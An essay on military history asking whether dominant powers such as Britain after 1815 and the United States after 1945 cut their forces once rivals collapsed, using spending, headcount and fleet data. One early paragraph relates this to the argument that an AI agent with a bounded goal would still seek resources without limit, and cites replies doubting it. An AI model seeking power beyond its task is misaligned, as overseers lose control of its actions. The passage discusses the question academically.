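# Whether dominant powers disarmed after their rivals collapsed

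## What would count as a dominant power disarming?

A dominant power, or hegemon, is a state whose military strength in its main arena clearly exceeds that of any other single state. Britain held that position at sea after the defeat of Napoleonic France in 1815. The United States held it after Germany and Japan surrendered in 1945, and again after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Each time, the dominant power had large forces that it had built mostly to counter the rivals that had just been defeated or had collapsed. It could keep those forces or cut them, and even if it cut them, its lead could grow if other states cut theirs faster.

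Scholars disagree about what dominant powers did after their rivals collapsed, partly because they disagree about what counts as disarming. In *Gulliver Untied*, the political scientists Gowa and Ramsay (2017) call the American decision to maintain its level of military spending perhaps the most puzzling outcome of the Soviet collapse. Yet Walker, in *Trends in U.S. Military Spending*, reports that this spending, adjusted for inflation, fell by a third during the 1990s. Many Americans had expected a peace dividend, meaning money freed for other uses when a threat ends and military spending falls. *The peace dividend and defense conversion in the United States*, a history of the years 1989 to 2001, helps to reconcile the two accounts. It reports that the defence budget fell from a peak, but that its lowest level in the 1990s still equalled the Cold War average.

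This history also bears on an argument about artificial intelligence. Some researchers argue that an AI agent with a bounded goal, one it can fully achieve with limited resources, would still gather resources without limit, because having more would always make success slightly more likely. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents may well seek some power without seeking it to a catastrophic degree. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power serves a wide range of goals, but thinks the idea might predict little. States are the best-documented security-seekers to compare with an agent that has a bounded goal.

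### Threat-tracking and persistence

Threat-tracking is the hypothesis that military effort rises and falls with the strength and hostility of actual rivals. Persistence is the hypothesis that military effort stays high after the threat that justified it has gone.

The reasoning behind threat-tracking is mostly ordinary economics. Forces have an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of the resources spent on them. When a rival collapses, another warship adds less safety than before, but the road or tax cut it displaces is worth just as much. A government that weighs costs against dangers should therefore cut military spending. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *War-Related and Defense Expenditures*, a study of British public spending, accept much of this. They write that defence spending depends to an important extent on world politics and on how a government interprets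 its own security needs, which leaves governments considerable discretion. They also quote the nineteenth-century British prime minister Robert Peel, who said, "If you adopt the opinion of military men, we are never safe."

The idea of persistence starts from the suspicion that military budgets rise more easily than they fall. *What goes up, must come down?* (2017), a statistical study of military spending since the Second World War, points out that models with a single effect for threat assume a shrinking threat lowers spending as much as a growing threat raises it. But officials and officers have good reason to ask for more money when danger grows, and self-interested reasons to play down what a shrinking danger means for their budgets.

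The two hypotheses predict different military spending after a rival collapses. If threat-tracking is right, the dominant power should make deep cuts soon after the collapse, roughly in proportion to the rival's share of the total danger, and keep spending low until a new rival appears. If persistence is right, cuts should be slow or shallow, spending should level off well above where it stood before the rivalry, and it may rise again without a new rival. Later increases therefore matter as much as the cuts, because a power that disarms and then rearms against a real challenger has behaved as threat-tracking predicts both times.

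The ratchet effect is a milder form of persistence, in which spending rises in a crisis and then settles above its earlier level. Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, who review the theory that war enlarges government, trace the effect back to Peacock and Wiseman, among others. The original finding was about total government spending and does not necessarily apply to military spending. In Peacock and Wiseman's figures, British government spending per head, at 1900 prices, rose from £5.9 in 1910 to £12.2 in 1928. Defence spending per head fell from £1.6 to £1.4 over the same period, so the ratchet in Britain's total spending did not extend to its armed forces.

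Under threat-tracking, only actual rivals count as threats. Planners can always imagine a rival that might arise later, and if imagined rivals counted, any military budget would fit the hypothesis. Arming against a hypothetical rival therefore counts as persistence.

Such arming may still be sensible, depending largely on two lengths of time. Warning time is the years between the first clear signs of a new rival and the moment it could do serious harm. Rebuild time is the years a power needs to restore forces it has given up, a process American planners of the early 1990s called "reconstitution". A state with ten years' warning and a five-year rebuild can give up forces and wait. If it has five years' warning and a ten-year rebuild, it faces five years of exposure, which is a decent argument for keeping some forces. A power may also aim at dissuasion, which means keeping so large a lead that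 potential rivals do not try to compete. But a lead kept as a precaution could help to turn a hypothetical rival into a real one because of the security dilemma, in which steps one party takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to arm.

### Five yardsticks

In *Measuring Arms*, Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use military spending data to measure several different concepts, including arms races, the distribution of power and the burden on an economy, and that missing values and measurement error threaten existing findings. Some of the disagreement over disarmament comes from using the same data for different concepts. At least five measures of disarmament are in use, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same episode.

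The simplest measure is the number of people who serve, but it misses any change in what each person costs or operates. Walker gives an American example in which the cost of military pay and benefits rose almost 80 percent after fiscal year 2001 while the number of active-duty and reserve personnel fell by almost 6 percent. This would count as a small disarmament by headcount but a large build-up by personnel spending.

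Inflation-adjusted spending tracks the resources going to the military from year to year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose database of world military spending starts in 1949, adjusts with consumer prices to measure what a society gives up, according to its *Sources and methods*. This doesn't measure what the armed forces get for the money. Military hardware has risen in price faster than goods in general, according to Walker, so a budget that is flat after inflation buys fewer ships each decade. SIPRI also leaves out veterans' benefits and demobilization costs, which helps here because the cost of sending an army home would otherwise look like continued military effort.

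The size of a cut depends on the starting year. In The American Prospect (2001), Lawrence Korb, a former assistant secretary of defense, says the claim that American defence spending had fallen 40 percent by the 1996 budget is technically correct only if one counts from 1985. He notes that spending had risen by slightly over 50 percent in the five years before that. Measured from 1980, the cut is only about 10 percent, because a rise from 100 to 150 followed by a 40 percent fall leaves 90.

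Defence burden is military spending as a share of national output (GDP, or GNP in older sources). It can fall without anyone disarming if the economy grows faster than military spending. Our World in Data's *Long-run trends in military spending and personnel* shows that the world's defence burden fell from 6 percent in 1960 to just over 2 percent in recent years, while inflation-adjusted military spending tripled.

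Comparing military spending with its level before the rivalry bears most directly on the ratchet effect. Walker puts American defence spending at 43 percent of output in 1944. The economic historian Robert Higgs, quoted by the Future of Freedom Foundation, puts it at 4.3 percent in 1947, the lowest point after the war. The share had fallen by about nine-tenths but was still three times its 1939 level. Choosing the "before" year is not always easy. Comparing American policy after 1991 with 1947, when the Cold War was beginning, would give a quite different answer from comparing it with 1939, before the United States had a large standing military.

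A potential enemy would care about a state's strength relative to other states. Analysts measure this as a share of world military spending, or as a ratio to the next strongest power or group of powers. Britain's two-power standard, for example, held that its navy should at least match the next two strongest navies combined. A state can disarm and still gain relative strength if others cut more. Walker found that the one-third cut in American spending in the 1990s took only six percentage points off the country's share of world spending, because others, particularly Russia, were cutting too. Higgs, a critic of American military spending writing for the Independent Institute, put the share at 30 percent in 1985 and 36 percent in 1999. The two findings cover different periods and use different compilations of data, so they don't strictly conflict, but either one alone would make the matter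 seem more settled than it is.

Relative spending is also an unreliable measure of relative strength. SIPRI warns that its figures measure inputs rather than military capability, and are better for comparisons over time than for close comparisons between countries. Walker notes that a million dollars hires fewer soldiers in the United States than in Russia or China. Weapons also remain after spending falls, so a collapsed rival can be poor but still well armed for some years. In Walker's comparison, Russia has more equipment than one would expect from its spending, perhaps because it still had stocks from before 1990.

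Brookings' *Defense Budgets and American Power* observes that the American defense budget is large compared with other countries' budgets but modest, as a share of the economy, compared with the Cold War. It concludes that such facts, though all true, are probably inconclusive. That seems right for setting next year's budget but too pessimistic for judging whether a power disarmed, because each measure can be used to answer a particular question, as long as nobody treats the result as the answer to a different one.

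### An invented example

Suppose a dominant power spends 100 units a year on its military, its main rival spends 80, and all other states together spend 60. Then the rival collapses, and a few years later the inflation-adjusted figures look like this.

| | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant power | 100 | 65 |
| Rival | 80 | 10 |
| All other states together | 60 | 50 |
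| Total | 240 | 125 |
| Dominant power's share | 42% | 52% |

The power's spending fell by 35 percent, from 100 to 65, yet its share of all states' spending rose from 42 to 52 percent. It used to outspend its rival by a quarter, and now it spends six and a half times as much. It also outspends all other states combined, which together spend 60, something it could not do at the height of the rivalry. And if it had spent 20 before the rivalry began, it still spends more than three times that.

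The remaining measures can make the power's disarmament look larger than its 35 percent spending cut does. If its economy grows from 1,000 units to 1,300 over the same years, its defence burden halves, from 10 percent to 5. Its headcount also halves if it sends home half its soldiers, even if it keeps most of its ships and aircraft.

The direction of the change fits the threat-tracking hypothesis, but its size fits less well. Before the collapse, the power spent about 71 units for every 100 that everyone else spent. At that ratio it would now spend about 43 units, but it spends 65. The extra 22 could be evidence of persistence. They could also be consistent with threat-tracking if they pay for things like guarding a coastline or running a staff college, whose costs hardly depend on the size of anyone else's forces. Deciding between these explanations in real cases requires evidence about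 what the money was for.

### Three things that people call disarming

After a war, almost every state, secure or not, demobilizes the army it raised to fight, because wartime armies are ruinously expensive and the conscripts want to go home. Shrinking a peacetime force is harder, since it means closing bases, retiring ships and dismissing professionals the state had meant to keep. A power goes further still if it gives up superiority by letting its lead over other states narrow or vanish. The power in the example shrank its peacetime force considerably but gave up none of its superiority.

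The word "demobilization" can blur these differences. It means releasing personnel and retiring equipment after a war or a long rivalry. In a 1988 paper for the Cato Institute, Higgs judged demobilization by spending alone, using a substantial decrease in real military outlays as the test. By that test, the United States demobilized after its build-ups for the wars in Korea (1950–53) and Vietnam (1965–68). Both times it released wartime forces without offering to give up its superiority over the Soviet Union.

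### Why a rival's collapse is the better test

Korea and Vietnam also show why a peace that leaves the main rival in place can't help us choose between the threat-tracking and persistence hypotheses. American military spending stayed high by older standards after both wars. Threat-tracking predicts this because the Soviet Union was still there, and persistence predicts it in any case.

When a rival collapses, the threat shrinks within a few years, while the dominant power keeps roughly the same territory, institutions and wealth. If its forces shrink too, that is evidence that they track the threat. If they don't, the old rival can no longer explain their size, and one has to look to other actual threats, to hypothetical rivals, or to the people who benefit from the spending.

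The effect of losing a rival is hard to isolate. In 1815 and 1945 the rival's defeat also ended a huge war, so military spending would have plunged whether or not dominant powers disarm when their rivals collapse. The more useful evidence is the level at which spending settled and what changed it afterwards. No world war ended in 1991, so the American cuts of the 1990s are easier to read as a response to the loss of the rival. But a recession was adding to the calls for a peace dividend, and some of the cuts may owe as much to that as to the Soviet collapse.

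## How far did Britain cut its navy after 1815?

The British navy grew to the largest size in its history during the Napoleonic Wars, then let most of its people go in about four years. Wilcox's *‘These Peaceable Times are the Devil’* (2014) puts the number of men released between 1813 and 1817 at 124,103. Parliament voted for a force of 19,000 in 1817, which implies that the navy let go more than four in five of the people it had employed at its peak.

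The wartime peak is a poor baseline, though. More useful questions are how many ships Britain kept, what level its naval strength settled at, and why it later rose.

### Counting the ships

Wilcox reports that the fleet shrank from 713 vessels in 1814 to 121 in 1818. Barritt, reviewing the historian Evan Wilson's book *The Horrible Peace*, writes that the number of ships in commission (crewed and in active service) fell from 551 in 1813 to 181 in December 1816.

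The later figures differ at least partly because the navy was still shrinking at the end of 1816, so a count from 1818 should be lower. The earlier figures are harder to reconcile. Naval manpower peaked in 1813 and fell a little in 1814, so the fleet is unlikely to have gained 162 ships in between. The larger count probably includes small or auxiliary craft that the smaller one leaves out.

Both counts also leave out ships that Britain owned but did not use. The navy often moored these in harbour "in ordinary", meaning in reserve. Their crews went home, but gunners, boatswains and other standing officers stayed with the ships, at least in theory. An unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare gives figures by ship type that fall much less. Battleships, the large ships that fought in the main line of battle, went from 152 in 1810 to 112 in 1820, and frigates, which were smaller and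 faster, went from 183 to 101. The article gives no source for these figures, so they are best treated as approximate.

| What is counted | Earlier | Later | Cut | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels in the fleet | 713 (1814) | 121 (1818) | 83% | Wilcox |
| Ships in commission | 551 (1813) | 181 (December 1816) | 67% | Barritt |
| Frigates | 183 (1810) | 101 (1820) | 45% | Weapons and Warfare |
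| Battleships | 152 (1810) | 112 (1820) | 26% | Weapons and Warfare |

Britain cut its navy by anything from a quarter to five-sixths, depending on the measure. Although the individual numbers are unclear, Britain fairly clearly gave up most of its crews and most of its ships in service, but far fewer of the big ships that would have taken longest to replace.

### Debt and safety

The timing of the cuts fits quite well with the idea that Britain shrank its navy as each threat receded. According to Barritt, Wilson argues that the navy demobilized in four stages. The first was in 1812, when it withdrew its fleet from the Baltic and took the ships out of commission. The second followed Napoleon's abdication in 1814. The third came in the spring of 1815, when the end of the war with the United States released another 25,000 men, and the fourth followed Napoleon's final defeat at Waterloo later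 that year.

But Britain was also deeply in debt. Wilson (2023), in *A Low, Surly Growl*, notes that public debt was higher relative to national output in 1815 than in 1945. Barritt puts the budget deficit of 1814–15 at £35–36 million and says the armed services took about 72 percent of public spending in 1815. By 1823 the navy took 9 percent of the budget. The 72 percent includes the army, so comparing the two figures overstates the cut to the navy.

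In 1816 the House of Commons ended the income tax, a large source of revenue that ministers had wanted to keep. Lambert, in *Sea Power, Strategy, and Europe*, says that Britain had to keep paying interest on its debt to protect its credit. The army and navy were the only other major drain on the economy, so they were the obvious place to save.

Debt and safety both encouraged disarmament at the same time, so it's hard to separate their effects. Still, the debt had been growing for two decades of war without producing cuts like these. In *How the Victorians Defended Britain with Andrew Lambert*, Lambert tells his interviewer, Moore, that the Scheldt, the estuary leading to Antwerp, was the only place on Europe's north-west coast where a large invasion fleet could assemble out of range of naval gunfire. He argues that the government of 1814–15 understood that Britain would have to keep spending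 at wartime levels as long as France held the estuary. Britain therefore made sure that France lost Belgium before it cut the navy.

On this account, Britain could safely cut its navy, and its debt made the cuts urgent. *Review of The Horrible Peace* (Clark 2024) summarizes Wilson's view that the pressure to save undermined Britain's ability to pay for military needs that continued after the war. If Wilson is right, debt may have made the cuts deeper than safety alone would justify.

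Britain cut its navy more than its army because it had less to fear at sea. In 1819 the opposition member John Calcraft complained that Parliament was voting 100,000 men for the army and only 20,000 for the navy, when in earlier peaces the two had been nearly equal and the navy usually larger. According to Hansard, the published record of parliamentary debates, Sir George Warrender, who presented the navy estimates, replied that a navy could expand quickly, while an army took a long time to recruit and train. He also said that earlier peaces were not comparable, because "the fleets of all Europe were now so reduced".

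The army also guarded against unrest at home, which had little to do with foreign rivals. Wilson describes soldiers violently suppressing a riot in London in 1816, and Britain coming close to revolution in the five years after Waterloo.

### What Britain kept

Warrender assured the Commons that the navy could be ready quickly for a new war, and some of the arrangements he described support him. In 1818 he explained that a ship with a wartime crew of 480 had only 300 men in peacetime but carried the same number of guns. According to his speech in Hansard, the navy also kept a higher proportion of skilled seamen in its peacetime crews so that the fleet could expand faster in an emergency. They could train the larger number of novices who joined later.

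The government also kept spending heavily on the ships themselves. For 1819 it asked for £1,631,628 for warship building, repairs and other extra works, on top of routine upkeep. That was more than the £1,131,000 Parliament had voted a year earlier for the wages and food of all 20,000 men in the navy, which suggests that Britain still cared about its fleet.

This spending continued for years. In February 1826 Joseph Hume, a radical member of Parliament who campaigned against government waste, said that Britain had spent £17 million on building and repairing ships since the end of the war. That is roughly the 1819 request each year, on average. Sir George Clerk, who spoke for the Admiralty, replied that Hume had misunderstood the building figures, but he didn't offer a different total. According to Hansard, he told the House that the ships laid up in reserve had never been in a better state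 and showed no sign of dry rot.

Britain also undertook large works at its dockyards. The engineer John Rennie had estimated that new works at Sheerness would cost £921,000, and the government then accepted an offer to finish them in four years for £780,000. Clerk defended the project as a way to avoid a £10 million scheme at Northfleet. Hume thought the Sheerness works were pointless now that steamboats could tow ships up the river to the existing yard at Chatham.

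Hume's point about steam also applied to the reserve fleet, since reserve ships can shorten rebuild time only while they are still worth using. He warned that many British ships would be "rendered wholly useless" in a future war, and that the new ones would rot in the dockyards like the old. He was early, but right about the direction of technology. By 1850, according to Lambert, the navy was largely steam-powered.

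The navy also kept its commissioned officers in reserve, putting them on half pay at the end of a war until it needed them again. Wilcox found that about 90 percent of them were unemployed and on half pay by 1818. Half pay was partly a way of keeping expertise. One commander, Septimius Arabin, couldn't get a ship, so he travelled in Europe and learned French and Italian to be more useful in another war.

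But not all of these officers were a planned reserve. Even in 1813, at the height of the war, nearly half of the officers who were theoretically active had no employment. In the last years of the war, the Admiralty promoted many men out of charity, to give them the higher half pay of a rank in which they would probably never serve. It also kept promoting officers in peacetime, issuing only 19 lieutenants' commissions in 1817 but more than 80 a year by the 1820s. Wilcox thinks the navy had to do this to avoid an ageing officer corps. The result was a long list of officers, and the navy had no proper system for retiring them.

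By 1826 half pay cost £896,000, according to Hume, or about a seventh of the naval estimates he was attacking. Some of the spending that looks like continued naval effort therefore went to officers whom demobilization had left without posts.

### Why the navy grew again

The number of men Parliament voted for the navy was lowest in 1817 and then climbed. It was 19,000 that year, 20,000 in each of the next two, 23,000 in 1821, 29,000 in 1825 and 30,000 in 1826. The number rose by nearly 60 percent in nine years, without a great war or a new naval rival. Wilcox points out that the votes tended to lag behind the number of men who actually served. But that number also rose from 1817 until the mid-1820s, apart from a slight drop in 1822.

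Warrender attributed the first increase, in 1818, to the state of South America, where Spain's colonies were fighting for independence, and to the need to keep a naval force at St Helena, the island where Britain was guarding Napoleon.

By 1826 the navy had more duties. Clerk told the Commons that growing trade with South America needed protection. The war between Greeks and Turks required ships in the Mediterranean, and the Caribbean had pirates. Squadrons off Africa and Cuba were trying to stop the slave trade, and the East India Company wanted help in its war with Burma. He said that even 29,000 men had barely been enough, and that the company would pay most of the cost of the extra thousand men for its war.

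This looks like police work for a country whose trade was expanding, and none of it was preparation to fight another great navy. It therefore fits neither hypothesis neatly. Threat-tracking, strictly defined, concerns rivals, and Clerk flatly denied that a rival caused the increase. But his explanation doesn't require the navy to have been arming out of habit either.

Hume suspected that ministers were asking for increases out of habit. He recalled that they had justified an earlier increase by pointing to the wars in South America, and the House had accepted it. Now the fighting with Spain was over and Britain had signed three treaties with the new states, but ministers were giving the same reason for another increase. He also recalled that a government finance committee had once set £17.35 million as enough for a permanent peacetime establishment of the army, navy and other services. If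 his figures are right, spending settled somewhat above that level, at £19.1 million in 1818 and about £20 million in 1821.

Clerk defended the navy's growth from 23,000 men in 1821 to 30,000 in 1826 by arguing that the larger force would cost no more than the smaller one had.

The foreign secretary, George Canning, said that if a servant told him his doors needed locks, he would order them without first inquiring into the general state of his affairs. This argument sets no obvious limit, because a house can always have more locks. Hume replied, in effect, that Britain already had plenty of defences.

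### Seven American battleships

Hume complained that members kept hearing how dangerous the American navy was. It had seven ships of the line, he said, and Britain had 509 ships of war.

The comparison is unfair because it sets America's largest ships against British ships of every size. If Britain still had about the 112 battleships that Weapons and Warfare counts for 1820, the proper ratio was about 16 to 1. Hume himself said that Britain had only about 130 of its ships in commission, and these were spread around the world. The figure of 509 mostly measured what Britain could eventually put to sea if it found the money and men.

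A lead of 16 to 1 was still enormous, and the United States showed little sign of trying to close it. An act of 1816 provided for a fleet of nine battleships and twelve frigates. The Americans then found that they mostly needed smaller ships to chase pirates and slavers, and in 1827 they laid the battleships up.

Other navies were no closer to challenging Britain's. Spain could not rebuild its fleet. The Ottoman Empire built up its own, but British, French and Russian ships defeated it at Navarino in 1827. France and Russia were more serious naval powers, but Weapons and Warfare dates the real revival of European naval building to the 1840s. Hume claimed that no other navy amounted to half of Britain's, and Clerk did not dispute it. Britain could make deep cuts without losing its lead, like the hypothetical power whose share of military spending rose even as it cut its own budget.

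### Collapse or reconstruction

Wilson and Lambert give very different accounts of these years. Wilson argues that the cuts left the navy unable to do much of what people later imagined it doing. Barritt quotes his conclusion that naval historians "need to be more sensitive to the collapse in postwar readiness". Wilson thinks this weakness limited Britain's power to impose the Pax Britannica, the supposed peace under British naval supremacy, between 1815 and 1825. It also explains why the government preferred to negotiate, since it could not afford a war and had few other choices.

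Lambert sees a deliberate plan in Britain's naval cuts after 1815. In the subtitle of *Preparing for the Long Peace* (1996), he calls the years from 1815 to 1830 a "reconstruction" of the navy. He now writes that Britain cut manpower while modernizing the battlefleet and rebuilding the dockyards. In his interview with Moore, he credits Admiral Sir Thomas Byam Martin with critical leadership on strategy and technology from 1814 to 1854. Lambert's 2025 book *No More Napoleons* extends the argument to 1914. In a review of the same title, Yeates explains the logic of the plan: Britain could manage its debt as long as peace lasted, and a dominant navy and careful diplomacy would help preserve that peace.

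Much of the disagreement between Wilson and Lambert comes from their use of different kinds of evidence. Wilson focuses on people. Barritt mentions his use of special minutes of the Admiralty Board, research on officers' careers, and memoirs, and Wilson stresses the pension records of ordinary soldiers and sailors. These are good sources for how many men the navy had and their condition. Lambert focuses more on strategy and equipment. Barritt and Bosbotinis (2025), in *No More Napoleons*, draw attention to his research on naval administrators, advisers on steam and gunnery, and the hydrographers who charted foreign coasts. This research is better evidence of what Britain was planning and building than of what it could have done at a month's notice.

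Both accounts could therefore be largely correct. Aspects of History's *No More Napoleons*, a review sympathetic to Lambert, says that the cutbacks of 1815 fully matched those of 1945, and also that "continuous and substantial funding" sustained Britain's naval capability. Both claims can be true if Britain mainly cut crews and spent mainly on ships and yards.

They do conflict over how quickly Britain could have fought, and evidence from the 1819 debate supports Wilson. Warrender promised that the navy could expand promptly, but Admiral Sir George Cockburn admitted that it had great difficulty manning even its few active ships. Some captains had spent six weeks or two months trying to complete their crews. Cockburn took this as proof that sailors had no trouble finding work. Yet Wilson estimates that there were about 100,000 fewer jobs at sea after demobilization, and Wilcox describes destitute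 seamen in London and an association founded in 1818 to help them. Perhaps many unemployed sailors did not want to rejoin the navy. Wilson notes that men who had hated the service often compared leaving it to leaving prison.

A reserve fleet without sailors isn't ready to fight, so "collapse" seems a fair word for readiness in the first few years. But France or Russia would have needed years to build a fleet that could exploit this weakness, and Britain still had the ships and dockyards, which take longest to replace. Lambert's case gets stronger as the period goes on. By his account, Britain was thinking mainly of France, whose unstable governments kept looking for glory. France in 1820 was a former rival that might become dangerous again, so the reserve fleet was somewhere between a response to a real threat and insurance against a hypothetical one.

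### Disarming by agreement on the Great Lakes

Britain and the United States had just fought a war along the Canadian border, and both had built warships on the Great Lakes. In the Rush–Bagot agreement, they limited themselves to a few small vessels on the lakes. If military effort simply followed hostile neighbours, Britain would have kept its squadrons there. Barritt calls the agreement "the world's first arms limitation agreement" and dates it to 1818, when the American Senate approved it, although the two governments had exchanged notes setting out its terms in 1817.

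Barritt says that cuts in naval funding drove Britain to the agreement. If so, Britain negotiated a reduction in the American threat because it needed to cut its navy, rather than cutting its navy because the threat had gone. The same thinking may have guided later policy, since Wilson argues that fear of another unaffordable war with the United States determined the settlement over Oregon.

This complicates the case as evidence that military spending tracks threat. Spending and threat fell together, but partly because Britain chose to lower the threat to fit its budget. It also shows a way out of the security dilemma. Each side could reduce its ships without exposing itself because the other was doing the same, on water that neither could easily reach from the ocean.

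### The French scares

Britain's response to France in the mid-nineteenth century is probably the best evidence that its spending followed threats, although it was slow. In 1840 French public statements about crossing the Rhine caused a crisis, and the king of Prussia asked the Duke of Wellington to command his armies if war came. Wellington took charge of the British army in 1842 and tried to build up its reserves. According to Lambert, a weak economy and the politics of the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, delayed improvements until the late 1840s.

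Then fear of a French invasion by steamships, which could cross the Channel without waiting for the right wind, made the public keen to spend on defence. Britain built costly artificial harbours along its coasts, and Lambert writes that by 1850 its navy was ready to take command of the Channel. An act of 1852 created a paid militia to defend the country while regular troops fought abroad.

Another round began in 1858, when the French emperor Napoleon III opened a huge naval base at Cherbourg, across the Channel from England. France also began to build a new kind of fleet, and Britain answered with HMS Warrior, an armoured battleship that Lambert describes as radical in design. He concludes that Britain won a costly arms race. These increases support the view that Britain's naval strength tracked the threats it faced, because Britain was responding to a real rival.

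The public's fear of invasion was an unreliable measure of the danger. Lambert believes that even Napoleon I was bluffing about invading England, and that the British government exaggerated the threat to raise taxes and recruits. If fear exceeded the danger in 1805, it could have done so again in the 1850s, although Cherbourg and the French ships were real. Britain eventually stopped increasing its spending. O'Shea's (2017) dissertation on British naval scares, *The Anatomy of Panic*, labels the years from 1868 to 1883 a "turn to economy". This turn started before Prussia defeated France in 1870–71, so the defeat can't have caused it, though it must have made economy easier to defend.

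### From practical lead to two-power standard

There are reasons to doubt that the two-power standard, which measured Britain's fleet against the next two navies, guided policy so soon after 1815. Ministers didn't appeal to it when they presented the navy estimates in February 1817 and February 1818. Clerk didn't appeal to it in 1826 when Hume pressed him to say what the fleet was for, although an established rule would have been a convenient answer. Some histories still date the standard to 1815. Weapons and Warfare, for instance, says that Britain was determined to maintain it after Napoleon's defeat. A popular version credits the foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, with stating the rule in about 1817.

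These omissions don't prove that Castlereagh never said anything of the kind. But Britain hardly needed the rule at the time. If Hume was right that no other navy amounted to half of Britain's, no two together could match it.

O'Shea dates the two-power standard later, to the late nineteenth century. He says naval officers created it when they had no recent experience of a major naval war to show them how many ships they needed. The next two largest navies were always those of France and Russia. Although the rule was vague, the public adopted it as a simple test of whether the navy was big enough. UK Defence Journal's *Minister rules out two power standard for Royal Navy* quotes a British defence minister who traced the standard to the Naval Defence Act of 1889. It certainly became the formal basis of a building programme then.

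The two-power standard based the size of Britain's navy only on the size of its rivals' fleets. Britain had to build more when they did and could build less when they cut, which makes the standard look like a way of tracking threats. But it would require Britain to match two navies even if both were friendly, or if the two countries would never fight on the same side. A dominant power that follows such a rule is protecting its superiority as much as its safety.

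O'Shea studies three naval scares, in 1884, 1888 and 1893, that each led to a massive peacetime shipbuilding programme. Campaigners, journalists and naval officers used the scares to overcome politicians who wanted to save money. O'Shea calls the fears credible, but argues that how people used them matters more than whether they were justified.

The last two scares, in 1888 and 1893, each came as the previous building programme was ending and naval spending was about to fall. O'Shea reports that the navy, along with many politicians and much of the public, had come to regard the earlier level of spending as unacceptably low. France and Russia were real naval powers, so Britain did have rivals to arm against, but the timing suggests that people were also partly defending the existing budget. In 1817 ministers had promised the lowest naval establishment they thought possible. By 1894 the prime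 minister, William Gladstone, had to resign because he opposed a larger one.

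## Why did the United States demobilize after 1945 and then rearm?

The United States cut its armed forces by about 87 percent in the 22 months after the Second World War, a larger and faster reduction than Britain made after the Napoleonic Wars, when it cut its navy by four-fifths in about four years. Correll (2016), a former editor of Air Force Magazine, writes that the United States had 12.2 million people in uniform at the end of the war, 7.6 million of them abroad. The government aimed to have 1.7 million in 1947. *The Formative Years*, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's official history, gives a figure of fewer than 1.6 million for 30 June 1947, when demobilization officially ended.

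Five years later the United States was spending heavily on its forces again, and by then it had a new rival in the Soviet Union. But American forces had kept shrinking for some time after officials decided that the Soviet Union was hostile, which is hard to explain if the United States was simply matching its forces to the threat.

### Bringing the troops home

The Army had planned an orderly demobilization. It gave each soldier points for length of service, time overseas, combat and children, and released those with the most points first. According to the United States Army's *Peace Becomes Cold War, 1945-1950*, the Army had released half of its eight million troops by the end of 1945.

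Dwight Eisenhower, the new Army chief of staff, realized in December 1945 that at this rate he would soon have too few soldiers to occupy Germany and Japan. When the Army slowed the releases in January 1946, soldiers demonstrated in the Philippines, China, England, France, Germany, Hawaii and California. Their families also pressured Congress. Ojserkis, in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, reports that wives founded more than 200 "Bring back Daddy" clubs, and that men stuck in the Pacific for lack of ships sent letters reading "No boats, no votes". The Army gave in and more than halved its remaining strength in the first six months of 1946.

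Releasing soldiers one by one broke up their units. *America's First Cold War Army 1945–1950* (Epley, 1999) describes the 91st Infantry Division, which had come home from Italy on its way to fight Japan. By November 1945 it had about 2,100 soldiers left and could not account for more than 4,500 others who had been discharged en route. Eisenhower told a congressional committee the following January that "units that we call units, are really not units".

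The United States also took worse care of its equipment than Britain had after 1815, when the Admiralty kept repairing ships it had no crews for. The Army had more than 28,000 tanks left over from the war, and Epley says only 6,600 still worked in 1950. The air forces halved their stock of aircraft by the summer of 1946 and cut up most of the surplus for scrap. Fifty of the country's 66 airframe plants closed in 1945. Some of this was sensible, since jets were about to make many wartime aircraft obsolete, but it meant the United States would need longer to rebuild.

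### The fall in spending

Ojserkis gives the following figures for military spending and its share of national output. The third column shows spending roughly adjusted for inflation, using American consumer prices. Fiscal years ran from July to June, so fiscal 1945 ended in June 1945.

| Fiscal year | Current dollars | 1950 dollars, approximate | Defence burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | $81.6 billion | $109 billion | 38.5% |
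| 1947 | $13.1 billion | $15 billion | 5.7% |
| 1950 | $13.5 billion | $13.5 billion | 4.7% |

Spending fell by 84 percent in two years in current dollars, and by about 87 percent after adjusting for inflation. The second figure may be slightly too high, because wartime price controls held official prices below what many people paid. The 1950 total includes the cost of governing occupied countries and some foreign military aid, so the comparison with 1947 is approximate.

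Higgs's figure for the low point, 4.3 percent of output in 1947, is lower than the 5.7 percent in the table. Much of the gap is probably because fiscal 1947 began in July 1946, when the government was still paying many troops it had not yet sent home.

### What the United States kept

Even after these cuts, the US military was much larger than it had been before the war. In fiscal 1939 the Army, including its air corps, had 187,893 people and a budget of just over $1 billion. In June 1947 the ground and air forces together had 990,000 people, and Epley puts the first peacetime budget at more than five times the 1939 one, which is still more than three times after adjusting for inflation. The Navy had 484,000 people in June 1947, compared with an average of fewer than 100,000 between the wars.

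Part of this larger force was dealing with the aftermath of the war. About half of the Army was overseas during demobilization, mostly in Germany and Japan. Eisenhower said that the Army's budget went "largely to the consequences of victory". The occupation troops, like the British squadrons that chased pirates in the 1820s, were not there to counter a current or future rival.

But officials also wanted a larger peacetime force than before as a precaution. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, they were determined that the country would never again be as vulnerable as it was in the 1920s and 1930s. At first, they were motivated less by Soviet hostility than by the memory of those years and of Pearl Harbor. This was arming against a hypothetical rival, which counts as evidence of persistence.

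The peacetime military was much smaller than planners had requested. During the war they had proposed 25 Army divisions, 70 air groups and 339 major combat ships. By mid-1950 the Army had ten divisions, nearly all far below strength, and the Air Force was struggling to maintain 48 groups.

Congress also never passed universal military training, which President Harry Truman requested in October 1945. Young men would have trained for a limited period and then returned to civilian life, so that the country could rebuild its forces faster without paying for a large standing army. Some opponents called the plan disguised conscription and feared that it would militarize American society. Others objected to the price of about $2 billion a year, or thought that air power and the atomic bomb had made mass armies unnecessary.

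### Soldiers, voters and the budget

Politicians had noticed the demand for demobilization before the war ended. In the November 1944 election, each party claimed it would bring the troops home faster. President Franklin Roosevelt told his budget director that after the war he wanted to put reducing the debt ahead of foreign policy or tax cuts.

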